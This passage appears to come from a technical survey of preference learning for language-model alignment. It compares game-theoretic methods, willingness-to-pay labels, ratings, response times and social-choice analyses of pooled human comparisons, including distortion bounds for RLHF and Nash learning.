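Pásztor and colleagues use a Stackelberg game, in which a Leader gives a response and a Follower sees it and tries to beat it. In Table 2, the Follower can beat A 60% of the time, B 70% and C 80%, so the Leader should give A. The Leader gains nothing from randomness because the Follower sees its choice, and without penalties there is always a solution in which neither policy is random. If the Follower keeps improving on the latest response, it goes from A to C, then to B, so a user can see every response in the cycle and pick one.

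In experiments with language models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the Follower consistently outperformed both RLHF and Nash learning, while the Leader did about as well as the Nash policy. The Follower also improved responses from models it had not trained with. It needs more computation because every answer requires a first draft. The similar results for the Leader and the Nash policy suggest that most of the gain comes from the second attempt.

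Koriyama and Liang's own method repeats the improvement step, choosing each new response at random. It moves from response x to response y with probability proportional to the reference policy's probability of y multiplied by the odds that people prefer y to x. Other measures of preference can replace the odds. This defines a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current state. After enough steps, the probability of each response stops changing, and these final probabilities are the policy.

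For Table 2 with a uniform reference policy, the first step gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.37, 0.38 and 0.25, almost the same as the policy from the Bradley-Terry fit with β = 1. The second step gives 0.40, 0.34 and 0.26, and the final values are 0.39, 0.34 and 0.27. This matches their general result for weak cycles, in which the first step is close to RLHF with a utility based on average preferences and the second contains most of the correction for cycles. But the final policy is not an equilibrium, because always giving A beats it 54% of the time.

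### What an average win rate hides

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, keep the game but replace the average win rate that players maximise with a risk measure, which gives bad outcomes extra weight. A policy that usually wins narrowly but sometimes produces something terrible can have the same average win rate as one that never does. A developer can apply the risk measure to differences between prompts, groups of people or the opponent's responses, and the paper's main analysis covers the opponent's responses.

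The most cautious measure is the worst-case win rate, which in Table 2 is 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. With a uniform reference policy and β at 0.1, the equilibrium probabilities become 0.67 for A, 0.24 for B and 0.09 for C, so the equilibrium favours A, as the Leader does. One policy can still learn by playing itself, which limits the computation needed. Horwitz and colleagues report better safety results with no statistically significant loss in win rate. They compared their method with other game-based methods, so their results do not show whether the game improves on RLHF.

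Bhatia and colleagues trace some of the trouble to asking people only for an overall preference. In their illustration, an autonomous car has two driving policies, one comfortable and one fast. Overall, 60% of people prefer the comfortable policy, but a majority prefers an even mixture of the two to either one. This couldn't happen if the mixture's win rate were the average of the two policies' win rates, because it would then lie between them. The researchers therefore collect a separate comparison for each criterion. The designer specifies which combinations of win rates are acceptable, such as at least 40% on both comfort and speed, and the program finds the mixture that comes closest to this target against its worst opponent. They call this mixture a Blackwell winner, after the mathematician David Blackwell.

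The researchers tested the idea with five simulated driving policies and five criteria, including speed, predictability and risk of collision. In overall comparisons by 50 people, one policy beat all the others, so it was the ordinary equilibrium. It also won under all nine weightings of the criteria that they tried. They then calculated a Blackwell winner for each of two targets chosen in advance and showed these two mixtures of policies to 41 people. One mixture was preferred to the overall winner by 66% of people, but 71% preferred the overall winner to the other mixture. The researchers report a p-value of 0.03 for the successful mixture. Correcting for having tested two mixtures raises this to about 0.06.

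The cars also sampled a new policy from the mixture every 18 time steps, so each drive combined several driving styles. People may have liked this combination as a distinct style, which would explain how the mixture could beat every policy in it. A language model that picks one whole response at random doesn't combine styles in this way.

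## How strongly one option is preferred

A win rate counts every win equally, so correcting a dangerous medical claim adds no more to it than correcting a spelling error. This matters because a policy can't give the best possible response to every prompt. Networks have limited capacity, and the penalty for leaving the reference policy limits how much the responses can change, so better responses to some prompts can mean worse responses to others. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, followed 100 validation examples through a DPO training run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the prompts had a higher loss than at the start. To make these trade-offs well, a developer needs to know how much each improvement is worth, and it isn't obvious that comparisons contain this information.

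### Two developers with the same data

Whitfill and Slocum prove that comparisons of responses can't always identify the best model, however many of them a developer collects. Their argument has five steps:

1. A developer has preferences between whole models. If these satisfy the four conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern, a model's value is the sum, over all prompts, of the expected utility of its responses.
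2. The data consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better response in each pair.
3. Not every model is feasible. Suppose the developer must choose between Model 1, which responds better to a medical question, and Model 2, which responds better to a request about style.
4. Two developers agree on which response to each prompt is better, but they weigh the prompts differently. One prefers Model 1 and the other prefers Model 2.
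5. Their data are identical, so any algorithm that uses only these data picks the same model for both developers. One of them gets the wrong model.

**Table 14: identical comparisons, different best models**

| | Gain from Model 1 on the medical prompt | Gain from Model 2 on the style prompt | Comparisons | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer of a health service** | 100 | 0.2 | One win each | Model 1 |
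| **Developer of a writing tool** | 1 | 5 | One win each | Model 2 |

The health service's numbers come from an illustration in the paper, and the writing tool's are made up. Each developer has a single, consistent set of preferences, so the problem would remain even if people never disagreed about which response is better.

The developer still needs to know how large the gap between responses to one prompt is relative to the gap between responses to another. Comparisons also leave a constant undetermined for each prompt, but it never changes which model is best.

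A different kind of comparison could show how strongly one option is preferred. If the developers in Table 14 compared the two models as wholes, one question would be enough to tell them apart. In the heart-transplant survey, for example, people compared the overall results of two allocation systems. This is harder with language models. Whitfill and Slocum estimate that a labeller might need weeks to decide which of two models they prefer.

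The proof also assumes that the labels contain no errors. If people make more mistakes when less is at stake, the two developers will produce different data after all.

### What the frequency of a choice reveals

The standard reply to the impossibility result relies on these mistakes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the developer of the health service picks the better medical response more consistently than the better style response, and the developer of the writing tool does the opposite. With enough repeated judgements, a learner can recover both developers' utilities.

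In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) used simulations with known utilities to test how well ordinary training recovers the utility differences. The correlation between the true and fitted absolute differences was well above zero for the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. There is also some evidence from real labels in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), which describes training ten reward models on the same binary comparisons in different orders. Human labels matched GPT-4's more often on pairs with a larger average score difference across the models.

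Whitfill and Slocum give the example of two corrections. One fixes an obvious spelling error in an otherwise identical response, and the other replaces dangerously wrong medical advice with accurate advice. People would choose the corrected version nearly every time in both cases. If both rates are 99%, the Bradley-Terry model assigns both corrections a utility difference of 4.6, and collecting more comparisons would only confirm this number. How often people choose the better response depends on how easily they recognise it, which may have little to do with how much the correction matters.

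The medical correction could even get a lower fitted value than the spelling correction. Recognising bad medical advice takes knowledge, so suppose only 80% of judgements favour the accurate response. Its fitted advantage is then 1.4, less than a third of the spelling correction's. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that a weak preference in the data may mean that the options were hard to evaluate, not that people were indifferent. Xing shows that comparisons alone can't generally separate utility from attention, and that a Bradley-Terry fit can rank options wrongly when attention varies. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare language models, Xing also found a cyclic pattern too large for sampling noise to explain.

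Near-unanimous choices also give imprecise utilities. An increase from 50% to 51% in the share choosing an option raises the fitted utility difference by 0.04, while an increase from 98% to 99% raises it by 0.7. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) reports that such strong preferences are not uncommon in the predictions of two existing reward models.

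Most datasets also contain only one judgement of each pair, so nobody can calculate how often one option is preferred to the other. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) gives an example with three paths across a grid. One path is good, one crosses bad squares, and one crosses slightly worse squares. An expert compares each pair of paths once and ranks them correctly. A Bradley-Terry fit with the usual penalty on large values scores the middle path exactly halfway between the other two, although it is almost as bad as the worst.

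A neural network can partly make up for having only one label per pair by pooling similar pairs. For example, a thousand different spelling corrections, each judged once, show how often people prefer such corrections. Having one label per pair therefore mainly limits precision, which more data can improve. The case of the spelling and medical corrections is a stronger objection because it would remain even with unlimited data.

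### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people for their willingness to pay. The labeller picks the better response and enters the most they would pay to get it instead of the other one. The advantage of money is that $5 is worth five times as much as $1, at least for small sums, whereas a response rated 5 out of 5 is not necessarily five times as good as one rated 1.

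The learner fits a utility function so that the difference between two responses is as close as possible to the stated amount, w. With enough data on every prompt and response, maximising this function gives the best feasible model, whatever the developer's preferences. There is also a version that adjusts the policy directly, called cardinal direct preference optimisation (CDPO):

loss(π) = Σ (βh − w)²

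As in IPO, h is how far training has raised the winner relative to the loser. The target for h is 1/(2β) for every pair in IPO, but w/β in CDPO. If β is 0.1, an improvement worth 0.5 has a target of 5, as in IPO, while an improvement worth 0.1 has a target of 1.

Five labellers provided over 25,000 of these judgements on responses from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's dialogue data. They reported that entering an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than only choosing a response. For part of the data, they stated values relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money. The researchers divided each labeller's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts to put all labellers on a common scale.

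In one example with a high value (6.34), the rejected response to a question about data structures was just "#NAME?". In one with a low value (0.13), both responses explained the term "nuclear family" accurately.

On new pairs, CDPO's implicit utilities predicted the stated amounts with 56% less squared error than DPO's. The amounts therefore contain a pattern that a model can learn, although CDPO had the advantage of training on the same kind of number. The distribution of the amounts is more peaked than a logistic distribution. Contrary to Whitfill and Slocum's argument, this doesn't contradict the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes logistic noise in repeated judgements of one pair but makes no assumption about how utility differences vary from pair to pair.

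### Three tests of willingness to pay

The first experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, which made it feasible to ask labellers which model they preferred overall. Training could adjust only the share of responses taken from each model. In this setting, DPO favours the model that wins on more prompts, and CDPO favours the one with the larger total willingness to pay.

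CDPO selected the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. In the 48 cases where they chose different models, CDPO was right in 44 and DPO in 16, with both counted as right if the labeller was indifferent. The difference is statistically significant, but it may overstate the benefit because Whitfill and Slocum tried several designs in a pilot and expanded the one with promising results. Labellers who had just put amounts on three improvements may also have judged the models by adding up those amounts.

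In the second experiment, an existing reward model supplied the true utilities, and the researchers trained the language model Mistral-7B with both methods. CDPO's gain in average utility over the starting model was 50% larger than DPO's, and CDPO did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. However, CDPO's labels were the exact differences in true utility, without the noise in human answers. DPO's labels gave only the direction of each difference, also without errors. The Bradley-Terry model therefore had no inconsistent labels from which to infer strength, so the experiment illustrates the impossibility result but does not test the reply to it.

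The third experiment trained the same kind of model on the human data.

**Table 15: results after training on human judgements**

| | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| **New pairs ranked correctly** | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| **Same, weighted by willingness to pay** | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| **Same, weighted by importance** | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| **Pairs that differ in substance** | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| **Pairs that differ in style** | 66.7% | 55.6% |
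| **Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard** | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how important each difference was and whether it concerned substance or style. As the theory predicts, CDPO did worse on style and better on pairs with more important differences. But both methods ranked new pairs hardly better than guessing. The results also vary greatly with β, which was 0.1 in the table. At 0.01, CDPO ranked 65% of pairs correctly and DPO 50%, while at 0.25 both ranked only 34% correctly, far worse than guessing.

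The win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of chat prompts, rose by only 2.1 percentage points. That was a relative increase of more than half because both models lost to GPT-4 nearly every time. The paper gives no margins of error for this experiment. The two methods scored about the same on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

The labels also have limits. Labellers stated what they would pay but never paid it. Whitfill and Slocum cite a meta-analysis by Murphy and colleagues as evidence that stated and real payments don't differ greatly. Overstating every amount by the same factor would not change which model is best, but it could change if people exaggerated more for improvements that sound important, such as medical accuracy. The five labellers agreed only about 67% of the time on a small set of shared examples, and each training example had just one labeller.

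Willingness to pay also depends on attention, because a labeller who doesn't notice dangerous advice won't offer anything to correct it. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) studies a related measure, the amount a person would accept to switch to the option they rejected. In its model, where the person's preferences are fixed, this amount measures how well they understand the choice. A low amount can therefore mean that a labeller is unsure which response is better, even if the difference between them is important.

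### Ratings against comparisons

Ratings on a scale are a more familiar way to collect numbers. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons in 2017 mainly because they found that people could compare options consistently much more easily than they could score them consistently, especially for tasks such as the backflip. They also wanted a cheap method that non-experts could use. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer a question, and the researchers estimated that 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

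However, they reported the difference in consistency without measurements. Their experiment on fitting scores, in which comparisons worked better for the robots, used exact totals from a program, so it could show which kind of data was easier to fit but not which kind people produced more reliably.

Later studies measured people's agreement directly, with mixed results. Kreutzer and colleagues found no advantage for comparisons, but *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) did find one in judgements of visual appeal. The rank correlation between each annotator's ranking and the group's, where 1 means identical order, ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. Annotators also used the rating scale very differently. One gave the highest or lowest score 10% of the time, and another 81%. Comparisons avoid this problem but have a similar one with ties. Some annotators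 never called a pair equal, while others did so for up to a quarter of pairs. Those who used ties more often agreed less with the group.

*SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for generated video, cites a rating study in which agreement was barely above chance in one trial, and cites about 89% agreement when annotators answered yes-or-no checklists. The two figures are hard to compare because the 89% includes agreement by chance. The paper adds that pairwise comparisons also become noisy when the two videos are of similar quality.

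Comparisons may not save much time over ratings. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judged how well captions described images. A rating took about ten seconds, and comparisons were not significantly faster, probably because reading the captions took much of the time. But participants found comparisons more natural and less ambiguous, and they agreed with one another more when comparing.

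These studies measure agreement on the order of the options, where comparisons should do well. A developer who needs the size of the differences might still prefer ratings, even if they are noisier. There is less evidence about the resulting policy, which is what matters in the end. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) trained policies for two simulated robots on ratings from eight people. The participants often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar true rewards, yet the policies were only slightly worse than those trained on simulated ratings. Both methods in the human test learn from ratings, so the test does not show whether comparisons would have worked better.

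In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested ratings from 1 to 10 against comparisons and four other kinds of feedback, such as demonstrations, in ten simulated control tasks. The learner received 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps, or an equivalent amount of other feedback. No type was best in every task, and other types matched or beat comparisons in many tasks. The scores of the learned utility function often correlated only weakly with the quality of the resulting policy, so a more accurate fit doesn't guarantee better behaviour.

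Metz and colleagues see these results as challenging the assumption that comparisons are better than other types of feedback. But a program supplied all the feedback and simulated human error by adding similar amounts of noise to every type. The experiment therefore could not test the usual argument for comparisons, which is that people make fewer errors with them. The simulated ratings also followed one consistent scale, unlike those of the annotators who judged visual appeal.

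### Graded comparisons

A compromise is to ask which response is better and by how much, with grades such as "slightly better" and "much better". The learner has to convert these grades into numbers. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a default that spaces the grades equally, so that grade 3 has three times the margin of grade 1. The loss usually subtracts this margin from the winner's lead. With a margin of 1, it increases a lead of 1 as strongly as the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss increases a lead of 0. Training therefore separates the options further when people choose a higher grade, but the numbering of the grades, not people's judgement, sets the ratio between the margins for "much better" and "slightly better".

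*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) instead treats each grade of preference as a range of utility differences and learns the boundaries from the data. It reports that this matches or outperforms fixed margins in tests of chat, reasoning and safety. The boundaries still depend on assumptions about noise, as the scale of a Bradley-Terry fit does.

Even rough grades of preference strength can help a learner. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) found that a reward model trained with margin scores substantially outperformed one trained without them. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* proves a theoretical advantage for finer grades if people's answers are right on average. Kaufmann and colleagues found a smaller benefit in MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers marked each preference as slight or clear. Using these marks raised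 accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

### Response times and agreement

Response times, which Alós-Ferrer and co-authors used to separate real preferences from errors, can also indicate how strong a preference is. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that recording them takes almost no extra effort and doesn't interrupt the person. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) finds them most useful when preferences are strong. If someone picks the same option every time, further choices add little information, but the speed of those choices can still show how strong that preference is.

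Response times also depend on the person and the length of the text. ResponseRank, the method of Kaufmann and colleagues, therefore compares times only within groups of similar judgements, such as those by one annotator. It sorts each group from fastest to slowest and fits utilities so that faster choices correspond to larger utility differences between the options. It uses only the order of the times, so it doesn't need a formula that converts seconds into utility. In simulations, it needed 61–83% as much data as an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to reach the same accuracy.

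Response times did not help on MultiPref, where annotators also had to grade and justify their choices. These extra tasks may have hidden any link between response time and strength of preference. Ranking pairs by how much their four annotators agreed worked much better, raising accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3 percentage points over the Bradley-Terry fit. It also matched that fit with about 30% fewer pairs, but collecting four judgements of every pair could easily cost more than using fewer pairs saves.

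Neither response times nor agreement would show which of the two corrections matters more. People would spot the spelling error quickly and agree on it, but they might take longer over the medical error and disagree about it. These signals can make a utility function more accurate at predicting choices, but like choice frequencies, they measure how easy a decision is. Grades and payments at least let people say that a difference matters. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, describes research on richer feedback as fragmented, and most of the results above come from different tasks and datasets.

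### Choices between lotteries

Comparisons can measure strength of preference if the options include lotteries, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. A developer could ask a labeller to choose between correcting the spelling error for certain and correcting the medical error with probability p. If the labeller is indifferent when p is 0.2%, the medical correction is worth 500 times as much as the spelling correction, which matches the ratio between the gains of 100 and 0.2 in Table 14. If the developer starts with p at 100% and halves it each time, p reaches about 0.2% in nine steps. Every answer is an ordinary comparison and requires no judgement about money.

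Whitfill and Slocum mention lottery choices only as future work, but experimental economists already use them. *I Choose For You* (2026) measures how people value outcomes for themselves and for others by finding the guaranteed amount they consider as good as a given lottery. Its questions give participants an incentive to answer truthfully.

The main difficulty is that people don't always satisfy the theorem's conditions. The forum post *The ordinal utility argument against effective altruism* cites the Allais paradox, a set of choices between lotteries in which many people violate independence by giving certainty extra weight. A labeller who does this would demand a higher p before giving up a certain spelling correction, which makes the medical correction look less valuable than it is. The developer can check for this by halving the probability of both corrections. The labeller should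 still be indifferent under independence, so a clear preference would show that the measured ratio depends on how the developer phrased the question.

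## Comparisons pooled from people who disagree

Lottery questions measure how much one person cares about an outcome. Most data sets mix answers from many people, often without recording who gave each one. Pooling the answers can create a preference cycle even when no one person's preferences contain one, and it can hide how much each person has at stake.

### Three consistent groups, one cycle

Take three groups of equal size, each with its own ranking of the responses A, B and C.

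**Table 16: consistent groups with a cyclic majority**

| | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1: A ≻ B ≻ C** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Group 2: B ≻ C ≻ A** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Group 3: C ≻ A ≻ B** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Share of all people who agree** | 67% | 67% | 67% |

Each group has a utility function, such as 2, 1 and 0 for its first, second and third choice, but no utility function fits the three majorities because they form a Condorcet cycle. The earlier example of one person who switches between these rankings gives the same figures. A Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same utility and predicts an even split on every pair. A pairwise preference model can represent the actual preference rates, and the equilibrium of the game between two policies then produces each response a third of the time.

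So a utility function describes each group well but the pooled votes badly. But a developer may care more about average utility across people than about predicting votes, and an average of utility functions is itself a utility function, so it never contains a cycle. If every group has utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for its first, second and third choices, each response averages 1 and the three-way tie is correct. Suppose instead that Group 1 likes B almost as much as A, with utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0, while the other groups have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0. B then averages 0.63, and A and C average 0.5. If people make no mistakes, they give the same answers in both cases, so fitting either kind of model to those answers can't show that B is best.

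Pooling can't explain every cycle. As the earlier test showed, no mixture of consistent rankings can produce Table 2, and the same holds if each person follows the Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities. At least some of the people who made those comparisons would need to have cyclic preferences themselves.

### What the fitted number measures

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley-Terry fit to pooled comparisons ranks the options by their Borda count, a score from voting theory equal to an option's average win rate against the alternatives. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a utility function that can assign any number to each option. It holds because the fit has to match each option's predicted wins to its actual wins, as in the earlier fit to a cycle. *Direct Alignment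 with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for the policy that DPO learns.

The Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A ≻ B ≻ C, and 40% rank them B ≻ C ≻ A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. The fit therefore ranks B first, although most people prefer A to B. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes this as favouring broad acceptability over strong support. A developer may want this from a chatbot, but it isn't explicit in the usual training objective.

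Here A ranks first when only A and B are compared. If C is a slightly worse paraphrase of B, adding it moves B ahead of A, although the set of answers has barely changed. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the number of copies in the data can affect the ranking. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and co-authors that gives less weight to responses that have many similar ones in the data. The developer then has to choose how to measure similarity between responses.

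Developers who collect several judgements per pair often keep only the majority verdict. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. In the example, A wins two contests, B one and C none, so this cleaning step changes the winner from B to A.

The Borda count also rewards strategic answers, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If everyone in the 60% group falsely claims to prefer C to B, B's average win rate falls to 40% and A comes first. Slightly more than a third of the group would be enough. To do this well, annotators need some idea of how others will answer, which an organised campaign is more likely to have than a crowdworker.

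The theorem's last condition is that the utility function can give every option any number. This matters in practice because real reward models compute all their scores from shared weights. If everyone prefers one response to another, an unrestricted fit always ranks it higher. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a utility function linear in fixed features can reverse a unanimous preference, because the weights that fit most of the other comparisons may put that pair in the wrong order.

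### When the ranking agrees with average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a utility function fitted to pooled comparisons generally ranks options by average utility if people's deviations from that average are independent across options and follow the same distribution for each option. Ordinary noise, such as small random differences in taste, can satisfy this condition.

When people disagree about a particular kind of content, pooling their comparisons can favour the majority at the expense of a minority. In one hypothetical example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns from the pooled comparisons to leave it out. This saves most users a little reading but deprives poorer students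 of information that could decide whether they can afford college.

If people make no mistakes, an option's Borda count is roughly its average percentile across people's rankings. A student who badly needs the information and one who mildly prefers it therefore count the same if they rank it in the same place. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving strong feelings more weight isn't always better, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

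The fit can rank options wrongly even when every majority preference agrees with average utility. In the earlier example with 60% and 40% groups, let the larger group's utilities for A, B and C be 1, 0.1 and 0, and the smaller group's 0, 0.2 and 0.1. The averages are 0.6, 0.14 and 0.04, the same order as the majority preferences, yet the fit still puts B first. A different training method can fix this case but not the general problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that for any method that always gives the same utility function for the same data, there is some population whose options it ranks wrongly, even with unlimited comparisons. This is because populations with different average utilities can give the same answers, as in the two versions of the three-group example.

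### How mistakes reveal strength

Mistakes can supply some of the missing information. Suppose 60% of people value A at 0.1 and B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. Average utility is then 0.06 for A and 0.4 for B. Suppose also that everyone's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with utilities multiplied by a number k, where a higher k means fewer mistakes.

**Table 17: the same people with different amounts of noise**

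| k | Share of votes for A | B's lead in the fitted utility | B's true average lead, multiplied by k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 38% | 0.51 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 44% | 0.25 | 3.4 |
| 50 | 60% | −0.39 | 17 |

When k is 10, the people who slightly prefer A choose it only 73% of the time, while those who strongly prefer B almost never choose A, so the pooled vote favours B. When k is 50, the people who slightly prefer A choose it 99% of the time, and A wins with about 60% of the vote. The majority switches from B to A at a k of about 16.

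A developer who raises k by hiring more careful annotators or giving them more time may therefore make the pooled vote a worse guide to average utility. Noise carries information about strength of preference only if people make more mistakes when less is at stake, and the earlier example of spelling and medical corrections showed how this assumption can fail. Willingness-to-pay judgements don't rely on mistakes, but a dollar may not mean the same to everyone.

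### How much average utility a method can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use a method's distortion to measure the damage. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the method's policy, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 5 means that some population gets only a fifth of the average utility it could have had.

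They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, that everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same k, and that comparisons are unlimited. They also consider one prompt at a time, which leaves out errors in generalising between prompts. (They write β for k, but β already stands for the weight of the penalty.)

**Table 18: distortion when k is large**

| | Any policy allowed | Policy must stay near a reference |
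|---|---|---|
| **Any method, with one comparison per person** | At least about k/2 | At least about k/2 |
| **Nash learning** | About k/2 | About k/2 |
| **Reward-model training and DPO** | Between about k and k²/4 | Can grow exponentially with k, or without any limit |

If someone picks the worst possible option over the best one 1% of the time, k is about 4.6 and the distortion of Nash learning is 2.34, so its policy achieves at least 43% of the best average utility. With no reference policy to stay near, the distortion of reward-model training is at most about 5.5.

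The proof for Nash learning replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. The curve σ(kd), where d is a difference in utility, has a slope of k/4 at d = 0 and flattens out on both sides. Between d = 0 and d = 1 it rises by s = σ(k) − 1/2, which is close to 1/2 when k is large. For any person with utilities between 0 and 1, it follows that

P(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ (k/4) × u(x) − s × u(y)

The right side is linear, so the inequality still holds after averaging over people and over the responses that two policies produce. Now let x come from the equilibrium policy and y from the policy with the highest average utility. The equilibrium policy wins at least half its comparisons against any opponent, so the left side is at least 0. Writing J for a policy's average utility across people gives

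J(best) / J(equilibrium) ≤ k / (4s)

which is about k/2 for large k. Reward-model training has a weaker guarantee because it picks the response with the best record against the responses in the data, not against the best policy. The proof has to apply the inequality twice to compare the two, which squares the bound.

No method can beat k/2 if each person answers only one question. An example with k = 4.6 and many responses illustrates this. Suppose 2.3% of people have a utility of 1 for one special response and 0 for all the others, while everyone else has a utility of 0 for the special response and 0.01 for the rest. The 2.3% choose the special response almost every time, and everyone else chooses against it only slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel, so people split evenly on every pair and no method can tell from the data which response is special. Yet its average utility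 is 2.35 times that of any other. With several answers per person, a method could in principle find the special response by noticing which answers come from the same people. Gölz and colleagues show that even then, the limit still applies to methods that avoid responses that lose to every alternative, including Nash learning and reward-model training.

### A reference policy can make things much worse

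The exponential result needs a mismatch between the responses people compare and the ones the policy can give. The construction by Gölz and colleagues has three responses, and works as follows with k = 10:

- Of every 1,000 people, 999 have utilities of 0.1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. The remaining person has utilities of 0, 1 and 0.
- C appears in the comparisons thousands of times as often as A or B.
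- The reference policy gives A and B equally often and almost never gives C. The policy can shift freely between A and B but can't move far enough to give C often.

Almost everyone prefers C to both alternatives, so the ranking of A and B depends on the rare votes against C. B beats C in 0.10% of comparisons, nearly all because of the one person in a thousand, while A beats C in 0.06%. The fitted utility function therefore ranks B above A. Since C is unavailable, reward-model training moves almost all the probability to B, which has an average utility of 0.001, compared with 0.1 for A. Nash learning chooses A because A wins 73% of direct comparisons with B.

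The loss becomes unbounded if the two members of each pair are not drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues consider this a warning for Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models with a Bradley-Terry fit and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

These are worst cases, and the one above is extreme. A developer who collects comparisons of the reference policy's own responses would rarely see C. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly reward-model training can do in that situation. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, takes up the mismatch and analyses a version of RLHF that clips the rewards. Its subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". Haghtalab co-wrote both papers, the stronger criticism of RLHF and the later defence.

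### What the equilibrium does not guarantee

Nash learning has the best possible worst-case guarantee, but its policy can still be poor for a particular population. With two responses, it always picks the one the majority prefers. For the people in Table 17 with k = 50, that is A, so average utility is 0.06 instead of 0.4. This loss is a factor of 6.7, and the guarantee allows up to 25.

The equilibrium also doesn't divide its answers in proportion to people's views. It always gives a response that beats every other, so a group of 51% can get its favourite every time while the other 49% get nothing. Halpern and colleagues add that near-copies of a response can affect the equilibrium, although exact copies don't.

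The guarantee also depends on comparing utilities across people. In Table 17 with k = 10, the smaller group values B at 1. If these people valued B at only 0.1 but their choices were a tenth as noisy, their k would be 100. They would choose the same way, because only the product of k and the utility matters. Average utility would then be 0.06 for A and 0.04 for B, so A would be better. By giving everyone the same k, Gölz and colleagues assume that people who choose more consistently care more, though some of them may just be better at the task.

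Average utility isn't the only reasonable goal either. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but someone concerned about fairness might prefer the first. Multiplying people's utilities instead of adding them would favour it, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

### Hidden types of annotator

Finding a compromise requires knowing how each person ranks the options, and single comparisons from anonymous people don't show this. Suppose people split evenly on all three pairs of A, B and C. Half may rank them A ≻ B ≻ C and half C ≻ B ≻ A, which makes B the natural compromise. But the same votes could come from half ranking them B ≻ A ≻ C and half C ≻ A ≻ B, which makes A the natural compromise.

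Several answers from the same person can resolve this. If each person compares A with B and A with C, A wins both comparisons or loses both in the first population, but always wins one and loses the other in the second. Halpern and colleagues report that, for utilities linear in known features, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the hidden types under mild conditions. Raheja and Pochhi state that learning the types requires rankings of at least three responses. The two claims rest on different models, but both methods link several judgements to one person, which anonymous comparisons don't do.

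An even split may also not reflect lasting disagreement. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) distinguishes three explanations for it. Everyone may be answering at random, half the people may firmly prefer each option, or nobody may have a preference but the interface forces them to choose. The first calls for averaging out the noise, the second for giving different people different answers, and the third for asking a better question, but we can't tell which explanation is right from one forced choice per person.

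Asking people the same question twice shows how much of their disagreement comes from stable differences between them. Suppose two different people disagree about a pair 50% of the time, while one person who sees the pair twice contradicts themselves 10% of the time. The gap of 40 percentage points comes from stable differences. If the two rates are equal, there are no stable differences. This assumes that memory of the first answer doesn't affect the second, so the questions need some time between them. Allowing people to decline to choose shows how many have no preference.

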